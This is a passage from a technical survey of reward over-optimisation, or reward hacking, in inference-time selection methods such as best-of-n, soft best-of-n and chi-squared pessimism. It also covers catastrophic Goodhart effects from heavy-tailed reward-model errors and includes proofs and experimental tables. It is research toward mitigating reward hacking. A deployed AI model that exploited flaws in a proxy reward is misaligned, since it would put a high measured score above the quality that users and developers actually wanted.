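|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | −5.6 | 0.9 | 13.1 | 12.4 |
| Llama-3-3B, GSM8K | −4.4 | 5.2 | 30.5 | 29.7 |
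| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | −12.1 | 4.2 | 63.7 | 53.2 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | −20.1 | 10.3 | 102.1 | 91.4 |
| Phi-3-Mini, MMLU | −5.6 | −0.7 | 16.2 | 21.1 |

With the weak reward model, best-of-8,192 was worse than drawing a single response, and pessimism prevented most or all of the damage. With the strong reward model, best-of-n often matched or beat pessimism. For Mistral-7B on GSM8K, it led by 10.5 points, with a standard error of about 1.8 on each score. The MMLU differences were within the noise. A preliminary test on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges open-ended answers, was too noisy to separate the methods.

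This comparison favours pessimism because Huang and colleagues tuned γ but not n. When they tuned n as well, the two methods performed similarly. They attribute this to the right-or-wrong rewards in all three main tasks, which make C_μ equal to C_max, so theory predicts near-optimal results for tuned best-of-n. The experiments support the claim that pessimism is safer at large n but do not test whether it beats tuned best-of-n when quality varies by degrees.

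A pessimistic policy can also be too cautious. On one GSM8K prompt that Huang and colleagues examined, ArmoRM scored the top correct answers above every wrong one. Best-of-n is then certain to be right once n is large enough, while the chi-squared policy still gives some probability to lower-scoring responses.

### Measuring win rate instead

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a different conclusion. (Adam Block is an author of both papers.) They object that mean squared error depends on the scale of the proxy, even though that scale has no effect on best-of-n. They also question whether true reward has a meaningful numerical size when people supply only comparisons.

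We can partly answer the objection about scale within the earlier analysis. Best-of-n uses only the proxy's ranking of responses, so its bound holds for any increasing transformation of the proxy. We can therefore take ε to be the smallest error that such a transformation achieves. In the original three-response example, this lowers ε from 0.158 to about 0.094.

Sriraman and Block instead measure a policy's quality by its win rate, the probability that its response has a higher true reward than an independent draw from the reference policy, with ties counting half. They measure the proxy's error by the pairwise error, ε_pw, which is the average disagreement between the proxy and the true reward in ranking two draws from the reference policy. A reversed ranking counts 1, and a tie under only one of the rewards counts 1/2. For A, B and C, ε_pw is 0.002, because the proxy is wrong only about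 pairs that include C.

They also use a finer measure of coverage, the excess mass

E_M(μ) = E_ref[max(0, w − M)],

where w is again the density ratio of μ to the reference policy. This is the part of μ's probability that rejection sampling loses with cap M, and it is at most C_μ/M.

Their upper bound on the shortfall in win rate against μ is a constant times

n ε_pw log(1/ε_pw) + E_M(μ), with M = n/log(1/ε_pw).

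The proof again compares best-of-n with a rejection sampler on the same draws. The error term is linear in n because best-of-n makes disagreements at most n times as frequent. If we ignore logarithms and use the bound C_μ/M, the total is about n ε_pw + C_μ/n. This is smallest at n = √(C_μ/ε_pw), where it is of order √(C_μ ε_pw).

Here, unlike for expected reward, no method can do much better than tuned best-of-n in the worst case. For any method, Sriraman and Block construct rewards with pairwise error at most ε and a target μ for which the shortfall is at least a constant times the smallest value of Mε + E_M(μ) over all M. Tuned best-of-n achieves this bound up to a logarithmic factor. They also prove that, even with a perfect proxy, matching a target whose density ratio reaches M can take about M draws, so best-of-n is also close to optimal in the number of samples it uses.

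Over-optimisation still occurs because the error part keeps growing with n. In the three-response example, the win rate of best-of-n rises from 50% at n = 1 to 91% at n = 38, then falls to 35% at n = 1,000.

To prevent the fall, Sriraman and Block propose a simple variant. Choose a cap M, draw n responses, and return one at random from the top n/M by proxy score, rounding up. While n is at most M, this is ordinary best-of-n. As n grows further, the output approaches the reference policy restricted to its top 1/M by proxy score, which makes no response more than M times as likely. The shortfall in win rate is at most a constant times

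E_M(μ) + M ε_pw + 1/n,

and no part of this grows with n. The developer still has to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain dominant where a decline at large n is not a concern.

They prove that the chi-squared policy's win-rate shortfall can exceed this variant's by any factor, even with the best γ. The chi-squared policy weights responses by the size of their proxy scores, which win rate does not depend on. The variant also does well on expected true reward in the original three-response example. The last two rows below are for large n.

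| Method | Best setting | Probability of C | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbs policy | t = 1.24 | 3.2% | 0.202 |
| Best-of-n | n = 34 | 3.3% | 0.872 |
| Chi-squared policy | γ = 0.102 | 2.9% | 0.912 |
| Random choice from the top 1/M | M = 10 | 1.0% | 0.970 |

The example makes the last method look better than it is, because B and C together make up exactly a tenth of the reference policy's responses. With M = 5, half of the output would be A and the expected true reward would be 0.485.

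Developers often measure win rate against a different opponent, such as a stronger model. If no response is more than L times as likely under the opponent as under the reference policy, the error part of both bounds grows by a factor of L. The 1/n in the variant's bound becomes √(M/n).

### Why the two verdicts are compatible

The two papers measure different losses. Sriraman and Block point out that the lower bound for expected reward relies on rare responses that barely affect win rate. In the construction with an ordinary, a good and a bad response, the bad one can be slightly better than the ordinary one. If the good response has a reference probability of 1%, n is 1,000 and ε is 0.03, returning the bad response instead of the good one lowers true reward by 0.95 but win rate by only half a percentage point.

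Win rate doesn't measure how bad a bad response is. If C's true reward were −200 instead of −2, every win rate in the example would stay the same and n = 38 would still look best. But the expected true reward at n = 38 would be −6.5, and a single draw would be the best choice. Win rate is a reasonable measure when only the ranking of responses matters, but it can hide how much rare, severe failures lower the expected true reward.

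Neither pairwise error nor mean squared error bounds the other. Multiplying the true reward by 100 gives a proxy with no pairwise error but a large mean squared error. Conversely, if many responses have almost equal true rewards, tiny errors in the proxy can reverse many comparisons. Sriraman and Block also prove that, if rewards are unbounded, any method's loss of expected reward can be arbitrarily large even as the pairwise error ε_pw tends to zero.

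For right-or-wrong tasks, the two measures of quality agree, because win rate is then 1/2 plus half the gain in accuracy over the reference policy. But the win-rate theorem gives only a weak guarantee for such tasks when the proxy gives every response a different score. Two correct answers, or two wrong ones, tie under the true reward but not under the proxy. At least half of all pairs are like this, so ε_pw is at least 1/4 however good the reward model is. This makes the error part of the bound large even for small n. The earlier result for targets with a small C_max therefore better supports using tuned best-of-n on mathematics benchmarks.

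### Penalising unfamiliar responses

All these guarantees allow for the worst errors consistent with ε or ε_pw. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that this makes the chi-squared method too conservative, since it penalises departures from the reference policy whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong. Their alternative, caution, lowers the scores of individual responses that look out of distribution for the reward model.

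The method first trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the policy, which requires prompts but no labels. At selection time, a large prediction error suggests that a response is unlike the training responses. The method subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from the proxy score and returns the response with the highest result.

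Yu and colleagues tested caution with a 3B Llama policy and the OASST reward model, for n up to 512. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K prompts. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
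| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Caution penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline in accuracy and raised peak accuracy by 3.3 points. Accuracy with caution still fell by 1.5 points from its peak, although the paper describes the improvement as monotonic. The paper's 15.5% figure is the relative improvement of caution's peak over the plain method's accuracy at n = 512.

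The penalty has to use the reward model's own features. At a weight of 0.8, accuracy at n = 512 was 81.0%, compared with 74.9% when the predictor learned the features of a random network. Larger predictors halved the prediction error on training data but gave slightly lower accuracy, perhaps because they also predicted the features of unusual responses well.

On the two unfamiliar tasks, ignoring the reward model worked best, which suggests that much of the benefit there came from choosing typical responses rather than from correcting the reward model. Some of the benefit may have come from choosing responses in the required format. In one pair that Yu and colleagues examine, the reward model scored a long, wrong answer that omitted this format above a short, correct one that followed it, while caution favoured the correct one.

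The theoretical support for caution is limited to a model with normally distributed features and linear rewards, where the proxy is correct along some directions in feature space and wrong along the rest. In this model, caution's advantage over best-of-n grows at least in proportion to √(log n). Caution has no general guarantee like 2ε√C_μ, and it cannot avoid the worst-case limit, because the true reward cannot be determined from the reward model's features. It can do better in practice only if the proxy's large errors tend to fall on responses that are unfamiliar to the predictor.

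## Soft best-of-n: temperature and sample count together

Soft best-of-n, which picks one of n candidates at random with weights exp(t r̂), gives the developer two ways to limit over-optimisation. Lowering n makes the method less likely to find rare responses, and lowering the tilt strength t weakens its preference for high proxy scores. The method approaches best-of-n as t grows with n fixed, and the Gibbs policy as n grows with t fixed.

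| | t = 0 | t fixed | t → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | reference policy | reference policy | reference policy |
| n fixed | reference policy | soft best-of-n | best-of-n |
| n → ∞ | reference policy | Gibbs policy π_t | responses with the highest proxy reward |

Aminian and colleagues point out that soft best-of-n is equivalent to adding independent random noise to every score and returning the candidate with the highest total. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution with a standard deviation of 1.28λ. With two candidates, the higher-scoring one is returned 73% of the time if it leads by λ, but only slightly more than half the time if it leads by much less.

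### How quickly it approaches the Gibbs policy

Verdun and colleagues start from the exact probability that soft best-of-n returns a response y:

π_ref(y) exp(t r̂(y)) · E[1/Ẑ],

where Ẑ is the average of exp(t r̂) over y and n − 1 other draws. The Gibbs policy has 1/Z in place of E[1/Ẑ], so soft best-of-n in effect estimates the constant Z from its own candidates.

Let w(y) = exp(t r̂(y))/Z, the density ratio of the Gibbs policy to the reference policy. The mean of Ẑ is Z(1 + (w(y) − 1)/n). By Jensen's inequality, E[1/Ẑ] is at least one over that mean, so the Gibbs policy makes y at most 1 + (w(y) − 1)/n times as likely as soft best-of-n does. Taking logarithms, averaging over the Gibbs policy and applying Jensen's inequality again gives

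KL(π_t ‖ soft best-of-n) ≤ log(1 + χ²/n),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the Gibbs policy to the reference policy. The guarantee is therefore useful only when n is large compared with χ².

For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. At low temperatures the constant is about exp(1/λ)/4.

| λ | Constant | n that guarantees at most 0.01 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 28 |
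| 0.5 | 1.38 | 139 |
| 0.2 | 36.6 | about 3,700 |
| 0.1 | 5,506 | about 551,000 |

Verdun and colleagues show that, for a fixed n, the divergence is at most δ if λ is at least 1/log(1 + 4nδ). With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the theorem guarantees this bound only when λ is at least about 0.27.

Verdun and colleagues also state that the 1/n rate cannot be improved, but their own example contradicts this. The example has two responses, with rewards 0 and 1. If both are equally likely and λ = 1, the exact divergence is 0.030 nats at n = 2 and 0.0009 at n = 10, which is close to a 1/n² rate. The divergence falls this fast because estimating Z from n draws changes each probability by an amount of order 1/n, and the KL divergence between two nearby policies is proportional to the square of such changes. The upper bound is still valid, but at n = 10 it is 0.021 nats, 23 times the exact value.

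Long responses need far more samples. Suppose a response consists of independent parts and its reward is the sum of the parts' rewards. Then χ² + 1 for the whole response is the product of the values for the parts. If each part scores 0 or 1 with equal probability and t = 1, the value is 1.21 for one part and about 16,000 for 50 parts. Verdun and colleagues show that choosing each part separately avoids this exponential growth, but the developer must then run the reward model on incomplete text at every step.

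### When softening helps

In the three-response example (A dull, B good, C bad but overrated), softening at n = 1,000 raises the true reward from −0.897 to at most 0.204, at a tilt strength of about 1.3. But best-of-34 achieves 0.872 without softening. Softening beats plain best-of-n at the same n only when n is above about 300.

Percentile scores, which put B and C almost level and far above A, change the result. At n = 1,000, soft best-of-n with a suitable t reaches a true reward of 0.97, higher than best-of-n achieves at any n.

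In terms of the added noise, λ should be large compared with the lead of the bad response (C) over the good one (B), so that the more numerous good candidates usually win, but small compared with B's lead over the ordinary response (A). Percentile scores allow such a λ, but the raw scores do not, because C leads B by two points and B leads A by only one.

### What the bounds imply about temperature

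Aminian and colleagues bound how far soft best-of-n can move from the reference policy when rewards lie between 0 and R. A candidate's score exceeds any other's by at most R, so no response becomes more than

n/(1 + (n − 1) exp(−tR))

times as likely as under the reference policy. The logarithm of this ratio is their bound on the KL divergence. The ratio also limits the effect of reward errors. By the argument used earlier for best-of-n, the average error is at most ε times the square root of the ratio, where ε is the proxy's root mean squared error under the reference policy. The table uses n = 1,000 and R = 1.

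| t | Largest probability ratio | KL bound (nats) | Largest average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 ε |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.00 | 1.6 ε |
| 5 | 129 | 4.86 | 11.4 ε |
| 10 | 957 | 6.86 | 30.9 ε |
| ∞ | 1,000 | 6.91 | 31.6 ε |

The KL bound is exact at t = 0 but loose elsewhere. For a Gibbs policy, KL grows at the rate t · Var_t(r̂), and the variance is at most 1/4, so the divergence at t = 1 is at most 0.125 nats. Soft best-of-n stays closer to the reference policy than the Gibbs policy does, so the same limit applies to it. The usual formula for plain best-of-n gives 5.91 nats.

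For their bound on lost reward, Aminian and colleagues replace ε with an exponentially weighted error ε_t, defined by

ε_t² = (1/t) log E_ref[exp(t e²)].

As t approaches zero, ε_t approaches the root mean squared error, and as t grows, it approaches the largest error on any response. An error of size a on responses with total probability p starts to dominate ε_t once t exceeds about log(1/p)/a². In the three-response example, a = 5 and p = 0.001, so this happens at about t = 0.28.

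| t | → 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε_t | 0.16 | 0.33 | 1.29 | 3.35 | 4.25 | 5 |

Take as the target a policy that always returns a response with the highest true reward. Let C* be one over the reference probability of those responses, and Ĉ one over the reference probability of the responses with the highest proxy reward. The value gap of soft best-of-n is then at most

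ε_t (√Ĉ + √C*) + R √(2 log(1 + (Ĉ − 1)/n)) + log(C*)/t.

The first term grows with t, so it favours a higher temperature. The last term accounts for the reward lost by not fully maximising, so it favours a lower temperature. The middle term falls as n grows and does not depend on t.

For best-of-n, the last term vanishes and ε_t becomes the largest error, ε_∞. A perfect proxy therefore makes the best-of-n bound the lower one. If the proxy has errors, the bound for soft best-of-n is lower when

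log(C*)/t < (ε_∞ − ε_t)(√Ĉ + √C*).

The condition in the 2025 paper uses squared errors here, although the bounds contain their square roots. If the responses the proxy scores highest are very rare, Ĉ is very large and some t will usually satisfy the inequality.

A lower upper bound does not prove a smaller loss. With unlimited n in the three-response example, the bound is 174 for best-of-n and about 33 for soft best-of-n at the best t. Neither bound is informative, because no policy can be more than 3 points below the target.

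The comparison also depends on an unnecessary step in the proof. Aminian and colleagues first derive the bound with the ordinary error ε, then replace ε with ε_t, which is never smaller. If we keep ε, the first term no longer depends on t, and best-of-n always has the smaller bound.

Coverage gives a better argument for softening. The same proof holds when Ĉ and C* in the first term are the coverage coefficients of the two Gibbs policies at strength t. These coefficients can be far below their limits, which makes the bound sharper. The table gives this sharper bound for the three-response example with unlimited n.

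| t | Error term | Temperature term | Bound | Actual value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 4.63 | 4.95 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 2.31 | 2.68 | 0.81 |
| 1.6 | 0.65 | 1.45 | 2.10 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.16 | 2.41 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 4.04 | 0.77 | 4.81 | 2.29 |
| ∞ | 5.50 | 0 | 5.50 | 3.00 |

The bound is lowest at t = 1.6, near the true optimum of 1.24. This result supports softening when n is very large, but it does not compare softening with drawing fewer candidates.

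### A test with a strong and a weak reward model

Aminian and colleagues tested soft best-of-n on AttaQ, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, using the small open language model OLMo-2 1B. They selected responses with either ArmoRM, an 8B reward model they considered close to the true reward, or the weaker 7B Beaver model. GPT-4o scored the chosen responses from 0 (harmful) to 2 (safe), and these scores served as the true reward.

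With the weak reward model, best-of-n got worse at large n, and softening reduced the decline. The paper reports no such decline with the strong reward model. The direction of these results agrees with the theory, but the paper shows them only as curves, with no table of scores. The judge's instructions defined scores of 0, 1 and 2 but then asked for an answer of "1, 2, or 3", which may have added noise to the true reward.

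### When true reward has a single peak

Khalaf and colleagues define inference-time reward hacking for any method with one parameter that raises both expected proxy reward and KL divergence. The parameter is n for best-of-n and t for soft best-of-n with a fixed n. Hacking occurs if true reward falls once the parameter passes some threshold. Under this definition, unlike that of Aminian and colleagues, an imperfect proxy causes no hacking as long as true reward keeps rising.

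Their theorem that the curve has at most one turning point is false in general, as the earlier counterexample showed. But it holds for best-of-n and Gibbs policies if average true reward rises and then falls as the proxy score increases.

Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four shapes for the true-reward curve: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise (which they call "reward grokking"), and immediate decline. They predict the shape from the slope of true reward at the bottom and top of the proxy ranking. The slope at the top does determine the direction at very large n, but the slope at the bottom need not determine the initial direction. Suppose true reward rises from 0 to 1 over the lowest-ranked tenth of responses and then falls steadily back to 0. Their rule predicts an initial improvement, but the expected true reward of best-of-n drops from 0.50 at n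 = 1 to 0.37 at n = 2.

One of their examples does have a single peak. The proxy score is the percentile u, and true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled to a maximum of 1. The true reward of best-of-n is then proportional to n/((n + 12)(n + 13)).

| n | 1 | 12 or 13 | 80 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true reward | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.03 |

### Best-of-Poisson

Sampling from a Gibbs policy by soft best-of-n can take many draws. For percentile scores, Khalaf and colleagues found an approximation that takes fewer, called Best-of-Poisson. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs ordinary best-of-n with that many candidates.

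The chance that all candidates fall below percentile u is u · exp(−μ(1 − u)). Differentiating gives the density ratio to the reference policy,

(1 + μu) exp(μ(u − 1)),

which is close to the exponential tilt of a Gibbs policy. In their numerical comparison, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence exceeded that of the Gibbs policy with the same average percentile by at most 0.007 nats. With μ = 10, it uses 11 draws on average and matches a Gibbs policy with t = 11.1. The bound for soft best-of-n would require thousands of candidates to guarantee similar accuracy at that t.

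However, the improvement over ordinary best-of-n is small. At the same average percentile, the KL divergence of best-of-2 is only 0.02 nats higher than that of the Gibbs policy, and that of best-of-10 is only 0.005 nats higher. The main practical advantage of Best-of-Poisson is that μ can vary continuously, while n must be a whole number.

### Finding the peak with HedgeTune

HedgeTune, also from Khalaf and colleagues, estimates the parameter value at which true reward peaks. It needs a calibration set of responses from the reference policy, each with a proxy score and a true score. The true scores can come from a stronger judge or from a reward model that takes too much compute for regular use.

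The algorithm converts the proxy scores to percentiles and then solves for the point where the derivative of true reward is zero. For best-of-n, the condition is

∫₀¹ r*(u) (1 + n log u) u^(n−1) du = 0,

where r*(u) is the true reward at percentile u. A standard root-finding routine solves it, and the algorithm rounds n to a whole number. In the example with the formula above, the solution is n = 12.5.

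For soft best-of-n with n fixed, the condition for the best t resembles the covariance identity for Gibbs policies. Each set of n candidates has a covariance between true reward and proxy percentile under the selection probabilities, and at the best t the average of this covariance over many sets is zero. Khalaf and colleagues note that their single-peak theorem does not cover soft best-of-n, and that simple estimates of its density are numerically unstable.

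For best-of-n, the developer could also use the same data to plot the whole curve with Gao and colleagues' pooled estimator and read off the highest point. That would be safer if the curve might have several peaks, since a root can also be a minimum or a lower peak.

Either approach works only if the calibration set contains the responses that cause the decline. In the three-response example, if the set contains no C, true reward appears to rise with n indefinitely, and the developer would choose an n that is far too large.

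### Results of tuning

Khalaf and colleagues first tested tuning t on a proxy with a known fault. A 1.4B model generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, and a reward model's scores served as the true reward. The proxy matched the true reward except among the top-scoring summaries, whose order it reversed. True performance was the chance that a selected summary beat a random one by at least 10%. Even when the fault affected only the top 5% of summaries, soft best-of-n with a tuned t improved on plain best-of-n by 10% once n reached about 50.

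This setup favours soft best-of-n, because the proxy is perfect on most responses and wrong only at the very top. In a second experiment, following the design of Coste and colleagues, Khalaf and colleagues trained 44M-parameter proxy reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model, with either no label noise or 25% of labels flipped. They trained each proxy with four random seeds and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts.

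As n grew, true reward often rose and then fell, especially with noisy labels or little training data. With some proxies, it fell from the start, so the reference policy itself was the best choice. In a few runs it stayed flat or fell before rising at large n. Where hacking occurred, tuned soft best-of-n reached the same peak as best-of-n and then stayed nearly level as n grew.

In these runs, softening mainly protected against choosing too large an n. A developer who could measure true reward well enough to tune t could also have found the best n and reached the same peak with fewer responses.

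### Adjusting the reference model's own temperature

Soft best-of-n uses the reference policy only to generate candidates. Wang and colleagues also adjust how much weight its probabilities receive, aiming for

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^α exp(t r̂(y)).

At α = 1 this is the ordinary Gibbs policy. A larger α favours responses that are already likely under the reference policy, and at α = 0 that policy's probabilities have no effect. The parameter t can also be negative, for a proxy that is wrong more often than chance.

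To sample from this policy approximately, draw candidates from the unchanged reference policy and run soft best-of-n on the combined score

t r̂(y) + (α − 1) log π_ref(y).

The convergence bound of Verdun and colleagues applies directly to this score. The number of candidates needed may be very large for long responses, because their log-probabilities can vary widely.

Raising α can penalise rare, overrated responses, but also rare good ones. In the three-response example, α = 2 lowers the odds of C against B a hundredfold. It also lowers the odds of B against A ninefold, so making B common again requires a stronger tilt, which favours C even more. The peak true reward rises only from 0.202 to 0.215, and reaches only 0.336 at α = 10.

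Wang and colleagues tested the idea on ScienceQA, a multiple-choice test with images, using the 7B LLaVA-1.5 model. Each question has at most five answers, so they could sample from the target policy exactly. They used a synthetic proxy whose accuracy they set. They tuned α and t on 200 questions and tested on the other 4,041.

With α fixed at 1 and t not allowed to be negative, the method was essentially HedgeTune. When the proxy was right on 40% of questions or fewer, the tuned t fell to zero and accuracy was the same as the reference policy's, 63.4%. Tuning α as well provides a better fallback, because a very large α always selects the model's most likely answer, which was right 66.1% of the time. Allowing a negative t improved accuracy further for the worst proxies, because an answer they scored highly was probably wrong.

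A second experiment used the GSM8K mathematics problems and four small language models. One model generated up to 200 candidates per problem, and each candidate's score was a weighted sum of its average log-probability per token under each of the four models. Wang and colleagues tuned the weights on 200 problems and tested on 1,119. The table gives accuracy averaged over n from 20 to 200. "Best of the best-of-n baselines" uses the most accurate of several untuned scores.

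| Generating model | One sample | Tuned weights, soft selection | Tuned weights, highest score | Best of the best-of-n baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 60.1% | 62.8% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 64.2% | 66.0% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 76.1% | 76.9% | 75.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% | 84.5% |

Taking the candidate with the highest tuned score was more accurate than soft selection for all four models, although the difference for Phi-3.5-mini was within the reported error. The experiment does not isolate the effect of α, because the weights of the other three models changed as well.

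Wang and colleagues also tried to predict good weights from the means and covariances of the score differences between correct and incorrect candidates, instead of tuning the weights for accuracy. If those differences are jointly normal, the best weights are proportional to the inverse covariance matrix times the mean vector. Choosing the candidate with the highest weighted score gave 76.2% accuracy for Qwen3-0.6B, close to the tuned result, but only 43.4% for Gemma-3-1B, slightly below the accuracy of a single sample. Wang and colleagues attribute this failure to a nearly singular covariance matrix, whose inverse magnifies small estimation errors.

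## When reward errors have heavy tails

The square-root bound on the shift in mean error holds only if the error's tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. If the tails are heavy enough, KL divergence does not bound the shift. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that some policies then reach an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, with no gain in true reward. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

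### Light and heavy tails

A reward has a heavy upper tail if, for every a > 0, the probability that it exceeds h falls more slowly than exp(−ah) as h grows. The average E_ref[exp(t r̂)] is then infinite for every t > 0. If the tail is light, the average is finite for some t > 0.

Normal and exponential distributions have light tails, while log-normal, Student-t and power-law distributions have heavy ones. Many of these heavy-tailed distributions have finite variance, so a developer can't tell from the variance of the reward error whether the error has a light or heavy tail.

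### Large proxy rewards at small KL

Suppose a class of responses has a reference probability of 10⁻¹² and a proxy reward of 10⁶. A new policy raises its probability to 10⁻³ and leaves the relative probabilities of all other responses unchanged. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is

10⁻³ log(10⁹) + 0.999 log(0.999) ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02 nats.

The expected proxy reward rises by about 1,000. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected true reward changes by at most 0.001. For comparison, if a reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, no policy at this KL can raise its mean by more than 0.2.

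The divergence is small because KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. A billionfold increase in probability gives a log ratio of only 20.7 nats, and only one response in a thousand has such an increase.

The general proof follows the same steps. Let p_h be the reference probability of a proxy reward above h. Raise it to g/h, keeping the relative probabilities of the responses above h unchanged. These responses average more than h, so for large h the expected proxy reward rises by at least about g. The KL divergence is at most about

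g · log(1/p_h)/h.

When the tail is heavy, log(1/p_h) grows more slowly than h, so the KL tends to zero as h rises, for any fixed g. The table gives the KL for g = 1.

| Threshold h | Power law, p_h = 1/h² | Exponential, p_h = exp(−h) | Standard normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.94 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.0059 | 0.99 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000013 | 1.00 | 500,000 |

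With a normal tail, it is much cheaper to shift the whole distribution, which raises the mean by 1 for 0.5 nats.

A second theorem covers light tails. The inequality behind the square-root bound says that, for any a > 0, a policy can raise the mean of a reward r by at most

[KL + log E_ref[exp(a(r − E_ref[r]))]]/a.

If the tail is light, this is finite for some a, so a limited KL allows only a limited rise. The rise tends to zero as the KL does. If the true reward is light-tailed and the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed, the two theorems together imply catastrophic Goodhart. Neither theorem requires an assumption about how the error depends on the true reward.

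The result still holds for a language model that chooses one token at a time. The score depends only on the finished text, and Kwa and colleagues show that a token-by-token policy can produce the required distribution over texts.

"Catastrophic" here means that true reward after optimisation is no higher than under the reference policy. The theorems do not show that it falls far below that level.

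### Why the penalised objective has no optimum

The highest possible value of expected proxy reward minus λ times KL is λ log Z, where Z = E_ref[exp(r̂/λ)]. With a heavy-tailed proxy, Z is infinite at every temperature λ. Capping the scores at B gives a problem whose optimum is a Gibbs policy, but the optimal value grows without limit as B rises. The uncapped objective therefore has no maximum, however large λ is.

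An exponential tail is an intermediate case. If the probability of exceeding h falls as exp(−h/b), Z is finite only when λ is greater than b, so the Gibbs policy exists only above that temperature.

A language model with a length limit can produce only finitely many responses, so their scores have a maximum and every Gibbs policy exists. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its actual range.

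An optimal policy can exist and still be unsafe. If ordinary responses score about 0 in the numerical example, the Gibbs policy returns the rare class more than half the time at any λ below 10⁶/log(10¹²), or about 36,000. Clipping all scores at 10 lowers this threshold to 0.36. But clipping can also discard important information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would ignore the difference between large and very large losses.

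They also produced the effect in training by running PPO on a 1B model. They treated a reward model's score as the true reward, then added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared to get the proxy reward. The training software adjusted the KL penalty to aim for a KL of 0.5. Midway through, the responses were reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later they were almost entirely "the", and the proxy reward passed 10⁹. Because the fault was built into the reward, the run shows that PPO can find such a policy but doesn't show that ordinary reward models have the same fault.

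### What independent errors do to true reward

If, by contrast, the error is independent of the true reward and E_ref[exp(t e)] is finite for every t, the error and true reward stay independent under the proxy's Gibbs policy. True reward therefore has the same distribution under that policy as under the true reward's Gibbs policy. The value gap between the two policies is zero at every temperature, and the error only adds to the KL. As λ approaches zero, expected true reward approaches its maximum, or grows without limit if there is none.

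Kwa and colleagues state this limit for all light-tailed errors, but it doesn't apply to exponential tails, because the Gibbs policy doesn't exist at low temperatures. They also assume the limit in the last step of their written proof, but the argument above proves it without this assumption.

They prove a similar contrast for a policy that picks at random among responses scoring above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the result depends on the ratio of the likelihood of an error of h + 1 to that of an error of h, for large h. If the ratio tends to zero, selection favours true reward, because a response with a higher true reward needs a smaller and far more likely error to pass. For heavy-tailed errors, the ratio typically tends to 1. An extreme score then comes from an extreme error, almost regardless of the true reward, and the selected responses are no better on average than ordinary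 ones.

Gui and colleagues worked out the corresponding limits for best-of-n when true reward is bounded.

| Error | Expected true reward of best-of-n as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal, independent | rises to the maximum |
| Laplace (exponential tails) with scale b, independent | rises to that of the true-reward Gibbs policy at λ = b |
| Student-t, log-normal or power law, independent | returns to that of the reference policy |
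| Normal, with a variance that depends on true reward | tends to the true reward at which the variance is largest |

Suppose reward errors follow a Laplace distribution with scale b, and 10% of reference responses are correct, with true reward 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones. As n grows, the accuracy of best-of-n levels off at 23% if b = 1 and at 94% if b = 0.2.

The last row shows that light tails are not enough without independence. If the worst responses have the most variable errors, best-of-n eventually falls below the reference policy. In one of the simulations by Gui and colleagues where this happened, the proxy still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly. Kwa and colleagues give another example, in which true reward is standard normal and the error has variance 4 when true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Almost all very high scores then come from that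 middle range. The average true reward of selected responses tends to 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but a higher true reward within the range still makes an extreme score more likely.)

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the tail of the error determines the outcome. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that goal and error are independent and concluded that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both are light-tailed. The two examples with unequal variances show that this conclusion fails for average true reward under some kinds of dependence.

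In simulations, the error variance alone did not predict whether optimisation would eventually reduce true reward. Kwa and colleagues ran best-of-n up to n = 65,536 with a true reward of standard deviation 2 and independent errors of standard deviation 1. With normal errors, true reward kept rising under both true-reward distributions tested. With log-normal or Student-t errors of the same variance, it peaked and then fell, and the peak came at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000 in five of six cases. The correlation between proxy and true reward was 0.89 in every simulation.

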